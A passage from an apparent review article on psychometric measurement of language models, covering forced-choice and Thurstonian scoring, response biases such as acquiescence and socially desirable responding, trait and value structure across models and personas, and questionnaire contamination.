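| Keying of the pair | Respondent chooses the first | Respondent chooses the second |
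|---|---|---|
| Both forward-keyed | 1 point for the first trait | 1 point for the second trait |
| First forward, second reverse | 1 point for each trait | No points |
| First reverse, second forward | No points | 1 point for each trait |
| Both reverse-keyed | 1 point for the second trait | 1 point for the first trait |

If the two statements in every pair are keyed in the same direction, each pair adds exactly one point to a respondent's total. Everyone who takes a 30-pair test therefore gets 30 points in total, which makes the scores ipsative. A respondent can score high on extraversion only by scoring lower on another trait. This forces the same negative correlations between traits as centring does, averaging −0.25 for five traits with equal variance.

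Oppositely keyed pairs hand out either two points or none, so the total can vary from one respondent to the next.

### Thurstonian item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate a respondent's traits from the probability of each answer. The Thurstonian version, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, applies this to comparisons. *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* (Bürkner, 2022) describes it in three steps.

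Each statement has a latent utility for the respondent, which is how strongly it appeals as a self-description:

*u*<sub>*i*</sub> = λ<sub>*i*</sub>θ<sub>*t*</sub> + ε<sub>*i*</sub>

Here θ<sub>*t*</sub> is the respondent's level of the trait that statement *i* measures, now expressed in standard deviations from the average. The loading λ<sub>*i*</sub> is positive for a forward-keyed statement and negative for a reverse-keyed one, and ε<sub>*i*</sub> is noise.

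The respondent compares the two utilities. In a plain choice, the larger one wins, apart from a constant that allows one statement to be more popular than the other. Only the difference matters, so anything that raises both utilities equally has no effect:

*u*<sub>1</sub> − *u*<sub>2</sub> = λ<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> − λ<sub>2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub> + ε<sub>1</sub> − ε<sub>2</sub>

For graded answers, thresholds divide the possible differences into categories. A seven-point scale, from "the left statement is much more accurate" to "the right statement is much more accurate", needs six thresholds. A difference between the third and fourth thresholds produces the middle answer, "about the same".

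Suppose "Am concerned about others" is on the left and "Carry out my plans" is on the right, both with a loading of 1. A respondent with an agreeableness of 0.5 and a conscientiousness of 1.5 leans to the right by 1.0. Okada and colleagues, whose version is described below, divide this by √2 to get 0.71 and use logistic noise. With thresholds at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the respondent has a 55% chance of preferring the right statement to some degree, a 22% chance of answering "about the same" and a 23% chance of preferring the left.

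The software uses many such answers to estimate the trait levels that make them most plausible. It also has to estimate the loadings and thresholds, which takes many respondents. To score a single model, a researcher would have to use loadings and thresholds estimated from people or personas and assume that the statements measure the traits in the same way for the model.

### Why keying matters again

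If both traits in the example rise by one standard deviation, each utility rises by 1, so the difference between them and the chances of each answer stay the same. Pairs that are keyed alike therefore show which of two traits is stronger in a respondent, but give little information about whether both are high or both are low. Thurstonian scoring cannot recover information that the answers do not contain, though unequal loadings help somewhat. If the loadings were 0.9 and 0.4, raising both traits by one standard deviation would change the difference by 0.5.

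An oppositely keyed pair behaves differently. If the second statement is "Shirk my duties", with a loading of −1 on conscientiousness, the difference becomes

*u*<sub>1</sub> − *u*<sub>2</sub> = θ<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub> + noise

Like a balanced scale, this pair combines a positively keyed item with a reverse-keyed one, so the answer now depends on the sum of the two traits. A sociable, diligent respondent chooses "Make friends easily", and an unsociable, lazy one chooses "Shirk my duties".

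But anyone who wants to look good will also choose "Make friends easily". Oppositely keyed pairs usually set an attractive statement against an unattractive one, so the answer reveals little beyond the respondent's ability to tell which is which. Bürkner calls this a paradox of comparative judgments, because the same pairs can seldom both resist faking and measure absolute trait levels. He suggests either looking for the rare oppositely keyed statements that are equally attractive, or improving alike-keyed tests with well-chosen loadings, graded answers and more traits.

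Schulte and colleagues simulated answers to tests of 5 to 30 traits, with statements in groups of three, and compared the estimated scores with the true ones. When all statements were keyed in the same direction, the correlation between respondents' true and estimated averages across all traits never exceeded 0.85, even with 30 traits and unusually strong loadings. With realistic loadings, the typical error in a trait score was at least 0.46 standard deviations, so a 95% interval around an average respondent's score would cover at least 63% of the population. Thurstonian scores usually had higher reliability than simple counts, but by no more than 0.1.

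The format also makes scores less precise when people take the test. In *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales*, Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019) gave Spanish psychology students the same 60 statements as ratings and as 30 pairs, a third of them oppositely keyed. They scored the ratings with and without a correction for acquiescence and social desirability. The forced-choice scores were considerably less reliable than the ratings, and Kreitchmann and colleagues concluded that the test would need more pairs. The uncorrected ratings had the weakest evidence of validity, while the corrected ratings and the forced-choice scores each had advantages. A balanced questionnaire with a statistical correction may therefore be the better choice for a researcher worried only about acquiescence.

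### Thirty matched pairs and nine models

The most thorough test of forced choice on language models concerns faking. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, began with 98 IPIP statements about the Big Five. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement was on a scale from 1 to 9. To check whether the two models were suitable judges, they also had them rate 100 adjectives, and these ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings.

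An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs in which the statements measured different traits but were almost equally desirable. The average difference in desirability within a pair was 0.03 points, and the largest was 0.18. For example, "Am concerned about others" was paired with "Carry out my plans" (both 8.87), and "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) with "Dislike myself" (1.02).

The researchers tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered as 50 personas. The researchers drew a random Big Five profile for each persona and turned it into a description, so they knew what the scores should be. Each persona rated the 60 statements one by one on a seven-point scale and also compared them in 30 pairs, with graded answers. It did both twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions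 to make the best possible impression. The researchers scored the ratings and the pairs with closely related item response models.

They measured faking as the average change in a trait score between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that change across personas. Nine models and five traits give 45 such effects per format. With ratings, all 45 were statistically significant, in the flattering direction, and similar in size to the effects in people told to fake. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 were significant. The effect shrank in every model, but some still faked noticeably.

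A format could also reduce faking by producing meaningless scores, so Okada and colleagues correlated the scores from the honest condition with the assigned profiles. The correlations were generally lower for pairs than for ratings, but most were at least 0.50, which the researchers consider acceptable. They recommend pairs when the situation encourages answers that make a model look good, and ratings when the aim is to recover a persona as accurately as possible.

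Part of this success may have a less flattering explanation in how the pairs are keyed. Twelve of the 30 pairs are oppositely keyed, which should help recover absolute levels. But all 12 involve neuroticism, the only trait whose high end is undesirable. If neuroticism is scored as emotional stability instead, all 30 pairs are keyed alike. Schulte and colleagues warn about this, noting that inverting a trait only moves the problem elsewhere.

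If a model fakes by raising its agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, openness and emotional stability by the same amount, its answers to such pairs will hardly change. The same is true of a persona that really has more of all five traits. The test resists faking largely because it barely measures how favourable a profile is overall, so the result doesn't show that the models answered more honestly.

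Because the pairs are insensitive to a persona's average level across traits, they are also limited in how well they can recover its profile. In the population from which the researchers drew the personas, the five traits had an average correlation of 0.31 when scored in the desirable direction. With traits correlated this strongly, a test that measured each one perfectly, but only relative to the persona's own average, would produce scores that correlate with the true ones at about 0.74. Unequal loadings could raise this limit somewhat. Some of the lost accuracy therefore probably comes from the design, and better models would not restore it.

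The rest may come from the amount of data, because 60 ratings provide twice as many answers as 30 pairs. Having fewer answers also makes each persona's change noisier, which shrinks the measured faking effect. But if nothing else changed, halving the number of answers would shrink the effect by at most about 30%, which can't explain a fall from large effects to mostly negligible ones.

The study provides less evidence about acquiescence. Both sets of instructions concerned honesty and impressions, and the researchers did not measure whether the models agreed with opposite statements. The claim that the pairs remove a tendency to agree follows from arithmetic and depends on the assumption that the tendency is uniform. The results also cover only personas. A model in its default state has no assigned profile to compare its scores with, so researchers cannot check them in the same way.

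The researchers randomised which statement appeared on the left. This keeps a position preference from consistently favouring one trait, but it doesn't show how many answers depended on position. Measuring that would require each persona to answer every pair in both orders.

### Ranking statements in groups of three

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, tested six models without personas, asking how similar statements were to their nature as an AI. The models rated the 120 statements of a Big Five questionnaire on a seven-point scale. They also ranked the statements in groups of three, where each statement was about a different trait and all three were roughly similar in desirability. The top statement earned its trait 1 point, the middle one 0 and the bottom one −1, with the signs reversed for reverse-keyed statements. The researchers presented each group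 in all six possible orders and averaged the scores over five versions of the test.

The ratings were seriously inconsistent. Li and colleagues compared forward-keyed answers with recoded reverse-keyed ones and turned the gap into an index from 0 to 1. Converted back to rating points, the average gap was about 1.0 for GLM-4-9B, 1.9 for GPT-4o, 2.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, out of a possible 6. The index ignores the direction of the gap, so the models may have agreed with opposite statements or rejected both. An AI could understandably reject both when the statements are about parties or moods.

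On the ranking test, the models scored between 0.78 and 0.93 on a consistency index, which measures how often a model puts the same statement of a pair ahead when the order changes. The index cannot fall below 0.5, and a model that ranked at random would score about 0.66. The scores show that position had a limited influence on the rankings, especially for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Every model except GLM-4-9B scored higher on this index than on the one for ratings, but the two indices measure different things, so the gap does not show that ranking measures personality more consistently than rating does.

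Li and colleagues also conclude that forced choice is less sensitive to temperature than ratings are. However, they varied the temperature from 0 to 1 only on the ranking test and collected ratings only at 0, so ratings might have been just as stable. On the ranking test, most models kept their traits in the same order at every temperature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 barely changed, while several others became less stable above 0.7.

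The paper's other main conclusion is that forced choice captures differences between models better. The evidence for this is mixed. Conscientiousness and agreeableness were nearly equal in the ratings, but conscientiousness ranked clearly higher in most models. GPT-3.5, however, differed noticeably from the other models in its ratings but was much more similar to them in its rankings. If a response bias caused its unusual ratings, removing the difference was correct, but ratings and rankings alone can't show whether that was the cause.

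The clearer gaps between traits may also come partly from the scoring. Ranking forces a model to separate statements that it would have rated equally, and points given to one trait leave fewer for the others. Extraversion was low to moderate in the ratings and much lower in the rankings. Li and colleagues think the lower score is closer to the models' real nature, since a model has no social needs. But a model that ranks statements about diligence, kindness and calm first has to rank something last, and extraversion would score low even if the model would describe itself as fairly outgoing.

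### Forced choice in tests of values

Forced choice suits values better than personality, because researchers who study values mostly want to know which ones a model prioritizes. A choice between two values measures this directly but, like a centred score, can't show whether the model endorses either value.

Researchers have begun to use such tests on a large scale. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) analyses eight models' responses to 366,120 forced choices, which are based on Schwartz's values and set in seven professional fields. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) uses Q-sorts, in which respondents sort many statements into ranks. The number of statements at each rank is the same for every respondent, so a tendency to agree can't raise the average.

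According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), researchers began asking models to choose between paired options because models struggle to use a rating scale consistently, and because each pair can be presented in both orders. The paper describes earlier work that fitted Thurstonian utilities to 23 models' choices among 500 possible outcomes. The preferences were highly coherent, and more so in larger models. This is evidence that choices can contain a consistent signal, but preferences about outcomes in the world are not traits, and coherence in one format may not carry over to another.

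Many value tests handle position bias by pooling answers from both orders. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), for instance, presents each comparison ten times in each order and adds up the answers. A model that always picks the first option then appears exactly indifferent, which is the problem that Won and colleagues identified. Researchers already have the answers from both orders, so they can fix this by reporting how often the two sets differ.

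It is still unclear how restricting the possible answers changes a model's apparent values. *GYROval* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence, much of it from multiple-choice surveys rather than pairs of statements. In one study, models' answers became almost random once the researchers adjusted for the order and labels of the options. This could mean that the models had no firm opinions, or that they had been choosing answers by position. In another study, cultural differences became stronger when models could answer freely. A third found fairly consistent values across multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

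## Whether human trait structure appears in corrected scores

Balanced keying, ipsatization and forced choice can each remove much of a directional bias, but the corrected scores may still not measure traits. Psychologists accept the Big Five largely because answers from many different people fall into the same pattern. If language models have similar traits, their answers should show a similar pattern once the bias is removed.

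### What a coherent structure requires

Corrected scores show human trait structure only if they meet four conditions. Items with opposite meanings should load on the same factor with opposite signs before recoding. The factors should be separable, so that a respondent's conscientiousness can't be predicted almost exactly from their agreeableness. The same loadings should appear in a second sample, and respondents should differ from one another by more than the noise in their answers.

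Tucker's congruence coefficient measures how well a factor reappears in a second sample. If λ is an item's loading in one sample and λ′ its loading in the other,

φ = Σλλ′ / √(Σλ² · Σλ′²)

By convention, two factors are considered the same if their congruence coefficient (φ) is at least 0.85. A factor that reflects only response bias can also meet this threshold. For example, if every raw item loads on a bias factor at 0.75 in one sample and at 0.6 in the other, φ is exactly 1. Only the signs of the loadings show that the factor is not a trait, because reverse-keyed items would load on a trait with the opposite sign from the other items.

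Factors found in language models can reach the threshold. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes 73 to 89 variants of each of three models, prompted or trained to show particular behaviours. Three factors appeared in all three sets of variants, with coefficients of at least 0.92, while random data rarely exceeded 0.58. The researchers created the differences between the variants and measured behaviour instead of questionnaire answers, so these factors are not evidence of human traits.

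Samples of people don't meet the conditions perfectly either. Peereboom and colleagues gave the HEXACO-60 to 365 British adults, and the expected six-factor model fitted poorly (CFI = 0.75). An exploratory analysis suggested seven factors, although most items still grouped sensibly. Language models should therefore be compared with people who answered the same items, not with an ideal pattern.

Few studies have looked for trait structure after fully correcting for acquiescence. Most have only recoded the reverse-keyed answers, so those that found no human-like factors may have missed them because of the bias.

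### Differences between default models

Zierahn and colleagues first assessed whether the items of five inventories were suitable for language models. The original items, written for people, did not meet their standard, but adapted versions could. They then gave the inventory that did best, a Big Five inventory, to 244 models from 49 families.

Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. The five factors did not appear, because four of the traits correlated at 0.92 or more, too closely to count as separate factors.

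The 3% is harder to interpret. If most of the other 97% comes from differences between traits that all the models share, such as higher scores on agreeableness than on neuroticism, the small differences between models could still be stable. If most of the 97% comes from inconsistent answers, averaging only partly helps. When 3% of the variance in a single answer lies between models, an average of 12 answers has a reliability of 0.27, and an average of 60 has 0.65.

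Zierahn and colleagues mention no correction for acquiescence in the summary of their results, so it could have made the four traits merge. On forward-keyed scales, acquiescence creates a correlation between unrelated traits equal to the bias share, ignoring noise. The bias share would therefore have to be at least 92% to produce the observed correlations, but Meyer and colleagues found 81–90%, mostly in small models. Reverse-keyed items quickly reduce the correlation. With three in ten items reverse-keyed, even a bias share of 90% gives only 0.59. Acquiescence alone is therefore an unlikely explanation unless the inventory had almost no reverse-keyed items.

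Social desirability bias can merge traits however the items are keyed, because a model that answers flatteringly raises its scores on all the attractive traits. Zierahn and colleagues found evidence of this when they compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, in which training had shifted the scores towards socially desirable traits.

Another result favours desirability over acquiescence. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* reports that models generally scored higher than people on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect, and that their scores were more concentrated. The test was the IPIP 50-item markers, on which eight of the ten emotional stability items are reverse-keyed, so acquiescence would have lowered the models' scores on that trait. Yet emotional stability was one of the two traits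 on which models exceeded people most. Models and people overlapped most on extraversion, which may therefore be the trait that stayed separate in the larger study.

One weakness of comparing base and tuned models is that some base models hardly respond to the content of the items. In Serapio-García and colleagues' study, the base versions of Llama 2 had alphas of at most 0.07 on every trait. Answers that ignore content average out near the middle of the scale, so any training that makes a model respond to content will move its scores away from the middle. This makes the size of the shift hard to interpret, though it does not explain why the scores moved in the desirable direction.

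Mixing base and tuned models in one sample can also create correlations between traits. Suppose half the models are tuned, tuning raises every trait by two standard deviations, and the traits are otherwise unrelated. The traits will then correlate at 0.50 across the whole sample. A correlation of 0.92 would take a shift of nearly seven standard deviations, which is possible only if the models within each group are very similar. Correlations among the tuned models alone would show how much the mixing contributes.

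Similar training is the best explanation for the small differences between models, but it doesn't by itself explain why four traits rise and fall together. Both findings make sense if developers train most models towards the same admirable character and the models differ mainly in how far that training has moved them. Acquiescence probably adds to the correlations, but desirability explains them better.

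In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) found a similar dimension across a much wider range of questionnaires. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models without personas, one item per conversation. They scored each questionnaire by the strongest factor in the models' answers instead of the official scoring key. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the 45 scores, and the next one for 12.0%.

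This method does not correct for acquiescence and may even favour it, because a strong bias can be the largest factor in every questionnaire. But if the component were only a tendency to agree, all the items would correlate with it in the same direction before recoding. Some items about emotional overwhelm and friendship at work had strong positive correlations with it, while some about impulsivity and loneliness had strong negative ones. The component is therefore more than acquiescence, unless recoding created the opposite signs.

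To interpret the component, three psychology interns rated 300 items without seeing the models' answers. Models high on the component agreed more with items about inner life and less with socially desirable ones. In a regression that included these two properties and four others, the standardised coefficients were 0.23 for inner life and −0.41 for desirability. The six properties together explained only 22% of the variation between items, so much of the component's meaning remains unclear.

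The result suggests why models can look emotionally stable. Agreeing with an item about feeling anxious is unflattering and implies having feelings. A model may reject the item because it has learned to give answers that make it look good or to say that it has no feelings, and either habit lowers its neuroticism score. The item "Sympathize with others' feelings" distinguishes these habits, because agreeing with it is flattering but still implies having feelings.

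Models disagreed less on many of these items when Plisiecki and colleagues told them to answer as a typical human. A score built from the items with the largest drop in disagreement correlated at 0.86 with the component. Much of what distinguishes default models on human questionnaires may therefore be how they handle questions that presuppose a human respondent.

Models could still differ from one another in stable ways without having human personality traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, found five factors in 25 models' answers to items written for language models. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, compared models' answers with six defining characteristics of personality and concluded that the answers did not fully meet any of them.

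### Repeated runs of one model

Peereboom and colleagues factor-analysed each model's answers from repeated runs after recoding the reverse-keyed items, but did not otherwise correct for acquiescence. The resulting factors made little sense for GPT-3.5 or the older GPT-4, except for two small GPT-4 factors with coherent items, one for honesty-humility and one for emotionality.

The temperature had varied between the original runs, which could have scrambled the trait structure. To check this, each model completed another 401 questionnaires at each of ten fixed temperatures. No sensible structure appeared at any of them.

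The older GPT-4's scale scores looked more convincing than its factors. Its honesty-humility scores correlated at −0.22 to −0.24 with the four dark traits. These correlations were in the expected direction, though most were weaker than in people. A researcher who checked only the scale scores could have taken this as evidence that the questionnaires worked, even though the items did not group into the expected factors.

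Peereboom and colleagues suggest that these traits may not exist in language models. Repeated runs are weak evidence of this, because if a model had a perfectly stable level of extraversion, its runs would not differ in extraversion and no extraversion factor could appear. The study shows that random variation within a model doesn't have the structure of differences between people, but it leaves open whether the model has a stable position on any trait.

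Correlations between traits can also change with the language of the questionnaire. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) reports that GPT-3's extraversion and agreeableness scores correlated at 0.71 in Chinese but at −0.26 in Japanese. In German, extraversion correlated at 0.46 with openness and at −0.43 with conscientiousness. GPT-3 is an old model, but a trait structure that changed this much between translations would fail the requirement that the pattern appear in a second sample.

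### Differences between personas

The best evidence for human-like structure comes from models that play many characters. Serapio-García and colleagues gave each model two Big Five questionnaires, the IPIP-NEO-300 and the BFI-44, under the same 1,250 prompts. If the scores measure traits, extraversion on one questionnaire should correlate strongly with extraversion on the other and less strongly with the other four traits. The table shows the average correlations, using absolute values in the last column.

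| Model | Same trait | Different traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 |

The researchers required an average gap of at least 0.40 between the two kinds of correlation. GPT-4o and the larger tuned versions of PaLM and Llama 2 met this threshold, but GPT-3.5 did not, and the base models failed completely.

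Serapio-García and colleagues did not model acquiescence, but the nearly balanced keying of the IPIP-NEO-300 limits its effect on these scores. Prompt wordings that made a model answer more flatteringly could have raised the correlations, but they would have raised both same-trait and different-trait correlations, so they can't easily explain the gap between the two.

Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores also correlated with its scores for valuing achievement (0.74), conformity (0.73) and security (0.59). Conscientiousness is associated with these values in people too.

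An exploratory factor analysis of the individual items gave less clear results. More than 72% of items loaded on the expected factor for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but fewer than 45% did for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The researchers matched each factor to a trait by the absolute size of its loadings, so this step did not test whether reverse-keyed items loaded with the opposite sign. For GPT-4o, the factor scores correlated with the ordinary scale scores at 0.90 for openness but only 0.41 for extraversion.

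Serapio-García and colleagues urge great caution about their own factor analysis. The 1,250 prompts used only 50 biographies, so they are not 1,250 independent respondents. The study's main tests used scale scores, which are a less strict test than item loadings. This may partly explain why their conclusion is much more favourable than that of Sühr and colleagues, who did not recover the five factors from personas' answers to the BFI-2.

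A second set of experiments told the models which traits to show. The prompts used 104 adjectives at nine levels of intensity, such as from "extremely" introverted to "extremely" extraverted. In 11 of 12 models, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the questionnaire score was at least 0.80. In one of the models that the researchers examined closely, changing one trait left the others fairly steady, although conscientiousness and neuroticism moved more than the rest.

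These experiments show that the models understand personality words and can follow instructions. If a prompt describes a character as talkative and bold, and the character then agrees that it is the life of the party, the questionnaire has measured the description in the prompt. The same objection applies to the personas that Okada and colleagues used to test forced choice, because they wrote each description from the trait profile that the test was meant to recover.

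It does not apply in the same way to the 50 biographies, which name no traits. To answer consistently, a model has to infer what such a person would be like and apply that inference to hundreds of items. But the inference may rest on stereotypes, in which case the factors describe the model's assumptions about how human characteristics go together.

### Digital twins of real people

Simulating real people allows a stronger test, because researchers can compare the simulated answers with the people's own. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models information about individuals, including their answers to earlier surveys, and asked the models to answer new questions as those individuals would. They varied how much information each "digital twin" received and how relevant that information was to personality.

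Zhang and Ma then used network analysis, which links items with related answers and sorts them into groups. They tested whether the items fell into the same groups for people and twins, and whether each item belonged to its group equally strongly in both samples, a form of measurement invariance.

On the first of two personality inventories, the twins largely reproduced the expected five groups. Gemma-4-31B did so regardless of how much information it received, gpt-oss-120b did so in four conditions, DeepSeek V4-Flash in three and Qwen 3.5 Plus in one. In most of the remaining comparisons, the twins partly recovered the groups. DeepSeek's errors mainly involved one reverse-keyed openness item.

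No comparison between people and twins met the stricter requirement of equal loadings. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, and the twins' were often stronger. A twin's answers may follow from one overall impression of the person, without the small exceptions that make real people less consistent. The twins' trait structure is recognisably human but too regular, so the same score may not mean the same thing for a person and a twin.

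Results were weaker on the second inventory, where the people's own answers did not form five clean groups and nearly all the twins matched them only partly. Reverse-keyed openness items were again a problem. The worst failure was with gpt-oss-120b given the fullest information, where the analysis had to exclude every agreeableness item.

Zhang and Ma also tried to correct the twins' answers using data from real people, in one case by removing the average difference between twins and people on each item. This nearly eliminated the differences in average trait scores but hardly improved predictions of each person's answers to individual items. It also did not correct for acquiescence, because it shifts an item by the same amount for every twin and so preserves any differences in how readily the twins agree.

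The most accurate twins received either all the available information or only the parts most relevant to the Big Five. In the second experiment, "relevant" included information that correlated above 0.5 with the traits. Giving a model such information is close to naming the trait, so the objection to persona prompts partly applies here too. But Gemma's items formed the five groups even when its twins were based on demographic details alone. Demographics are a weak guide to an individual's personality, so the grouping must have come largely from something other than the facts about each person.

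### The circle of values

Rozen and colleagues tested whether the models' value scores formed Schwartz's circle by mapping the correlations between values across 300 completed questionnaires for each model and prompt. They apparently did not centre the scores.

They rotated and shifted each map to fit a human map based on data from 53,472 people, then measured the remaining distance, where zero would be a perfect match. The table summarises the results across models and two temperatures.

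| Prompt | Median distance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions only | 0.69 | 0.42–0.92 |
| Demographic details | 0.42 | 0.15–0.75 |
| Name and title | 0.38 | 0.12–0.71 |
| Persona written by the model | 0.35 | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.14 | 0.10–0.23 |

With basic instructions, the models either gave almost the same answers every time or gave inconsistent answers about the same value, and the circle did not appear clearly. Rozen and colleagues conclude that a model is not an individual with a coherent set of values. But as with other repeated runs, the answers may have varied too little to reveal a structure.

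The circle appeared reliably only with the value anchor, which tells the model to answer as a person who holds one particular value. Rozen and colleagues explain that the anchored value scores highest, its neighbours on the circle score fairly high, and the values opposite score lowest. Averaged over the anchors, the scores roughly follow a cosine curve in all the models except Gemma 2 9B.

Such a curve is enough to produce the whole circle. Suppose value *v* lies at angle φ<sub>*v*</sub> and an anchor at angle α gives it a score of *c* · cos(φ<sub>*v*</sub> − α) above or below the average. If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between values *v* and *w* is

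*r* = cos(φ<sub>*v*</sub> − φ<sub>*w*</sub>)

Neighbouring values therefore correlate at nearly +1 and opposite values at −1. The prompts created the differences between respondents, one value at a time, but did not specify which other values should rise or fall. The models supplied those relationships, which is good evidence that they represent how human values relate but little evidence that they hold any of those values.

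Names are a harder test because they do not refer to values. With names alone, Gemma 2 9B came within 0.12 of the human map at the higher temperature, about as close as most models came with anchors. Gemini Pro's distances were 0.71 and 0.57. The circle can therefore appear without an anchor, though it does not do so in every model.

Some of the structure may also come from the models keeping their answers consistent within one questionnaire, since they saw all 57 portraits at once in the main analysis.

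### Structure from the wording of items

Trait structure can appear without any respondents. For *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022), researchers placed each personality adjective in sentences about someone's personality and analysed language models' representations of the missing words in those sentences. According to Pellert and colleagues, three of the five resulting factors adequately matched those from human ratings. The weaker factors depended on the sentence's phrasing. The average congruence of the fourth and fifth components across pairs of phrasings was 0.45, far below 0.85.

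Pellert and colleagues explained 55% of the variance in human data from the text of the PVQ-RR alone, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.74. A model that gave similar answers to similarly worded portraits could reproduce a large part of the circle of values without holding any values.

An item's wording is a much better guide to which items it belongs with than to which ones are its opposites. "I am meticulous" and "I am rather careless" are about the same subject and share most of their grammar, so their embeddings are similar, even though people's answers to them should correlate negatively. Pellert and colleagues note that earlier studies using embeddings had the same problem. Subtracting the average embedding widened the range of correlations on three personality questionnaires, but that does not show that each reverse-keyed item ended up with the correct sign.

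Opposite loadings for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are the most informative of the four conditions, because neither similar wording nor acquiescence produces them. Similar wording can group ten extraversion items together, but the respondent has to process the items' meaning to agree with five and reject the five that are reverse-keyed.

Models could have traits even if the wording explanation is correct, because people, who do have personalities, also give related answers to items with similar meanings. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) reports that, in both German and English, similarity in meaning between items predicted how strongly people's answers to them correlated. The analysis ignored whether the correlations were positive or negative. Since the text already predicts part of the pattern, finding that pattern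 in a model's answers adds little evidence of a trait. Structure that the wording does not predict would be stronger evidence, as would scores that predict what the model does elsewhere.

### Structure from memory

A model may also have seen the questionnaire, its scoring rules or published results during training. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the BFI-44 and the PVQ-40. They asked the models to recite items, fill in a missing keyword, identify the trait or value an item measures, state the score for each answer and choose the answer that would produce a given score.

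The models seldom reproduced items word for word, partly because some refused to. They filled in the correct keyword for 36% of the BFI-44 items and 59% of the PVQ-40 items, while GPT-5 reached 82% and 85%. They matched items to traits almost perfectly, with average F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.98 on the BFI-44 and 0.92 on the PVQ-40. Eleven of the 21 models scored the BFI-44's answer options without error, including those for reverse-keyed items.

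Most models could also choose answers to match a target score. When told to get a 1, a 3 or a 5 on a BFI-44 item, they missed by 0.35 points on average, whereas always choosing the middle option would miss by 1.33. Five models, including GPT-5, never missed, so they could produce a perfectly coherent Big Five profile on request.

Han and colleagues interpret all of this as contamination, but some of the tasks don't require memory. Anyone who understands English can tell that "talkative" describes extraversion and work out which answer makes a person look more extraverted. Recovering an exact keyword is better evidence of memory, though context also helps a model guess the word. A comparison with newly written items would show how much of the models' performance came from memorisation rather than understanding.

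Models that can aim for a score when asked also don't necessarily do so unasked. If they used the scoring key by default to present a consistent character, they would agree with an item and reject its opposite. Meyer and colleagues found that most of the differences between models came from responding the same way to an item and its opposite, though stronger models may make more use of what they know about the key.

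One of Peereboom and colleagues' questionnaires offers a limited check on whether models' answers rely on memory of the questionnaire from training. The Dark Side of Humanity Scale appeared in December 2021, three months after the training data of GPT-3.5 and the older GPT-4 ended. These models' answers to its items had too little in common for a factor analysis, while their answers to the older HEXACO-60 could be analysed. Memory could explain the difference, but so could the content, because models rarely endorse items such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt" and answers that hardly vary cannot form factors.

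Researchers could separate these explanations better by giving the same personas a published questionnaire and a new one with equivalent items. The structure should weaken on the new items if it comes from memory, and persist if it comes from understanding what the items mean. Both questionnaires should also be balanced between forward- and reverse-keyed items so that acquiescence isn't mistaken for either.

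## Questionnaires written for language models and what their scores predict

Human personality questionnaires ask about parties, moods and friends, and a language model has none of these. If that mismatch is why models' scores show so little trait structure, scores from statements about how models behave should show more of it, and they should also match what the models do.

Contreras tested both predictions with 300 new items about chatbot habits, such as refusing harmless requests, adding caveats and agreeing too readily with users. Of these, 240 are statements that a model rates from 1 to 5, with 20 for each of 12 candidate dimensions, about half of them reverse-keyed. The statements describe habits instead of feelings and avoid words like "always", because statements with such words tend to get the same answer from every model. The other 60 items describe a user's request and offer four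 possible replies in random order. The 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

### Five factors from 240 statements

Contreras looked for factors in the ratings from half of the runs and checked them on the other half. The final set has 100 of the 240 statements, grouped into five factors: responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (staying in scope and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (originality and confidence) and verbosity (unrequested additions). Alpha was at least 0.930 on every scale, and the congruence between the halves was at least 0.957.

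The congruence shows that the same 25 models gave steady answers, but not that other models would produce the same factors. Leaving out one developer's models at a time was a harder test. Each time, at least 90 of the 100 statements stayed with the same factor, although congruence for verbosity fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models.

The factor model also fitted poorly. The CFI was 0.53 when each statement could load on only one factor and 0.65 when it could load on several, far below the 0.90 minimum that Contreras had set in advance. With only 25 models, chance could easily affect how the 240 statements sort into groups.

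### What happened to the reverse-keyed statements

Balanced keying would remove most of the effect of a tendency to agree from scores on the 12 original dimensions. But the factor analysis regrouped the statements into five final scales. The table shows how many statements in each scale were originally reverse-keyed and how agreement now affects the score.

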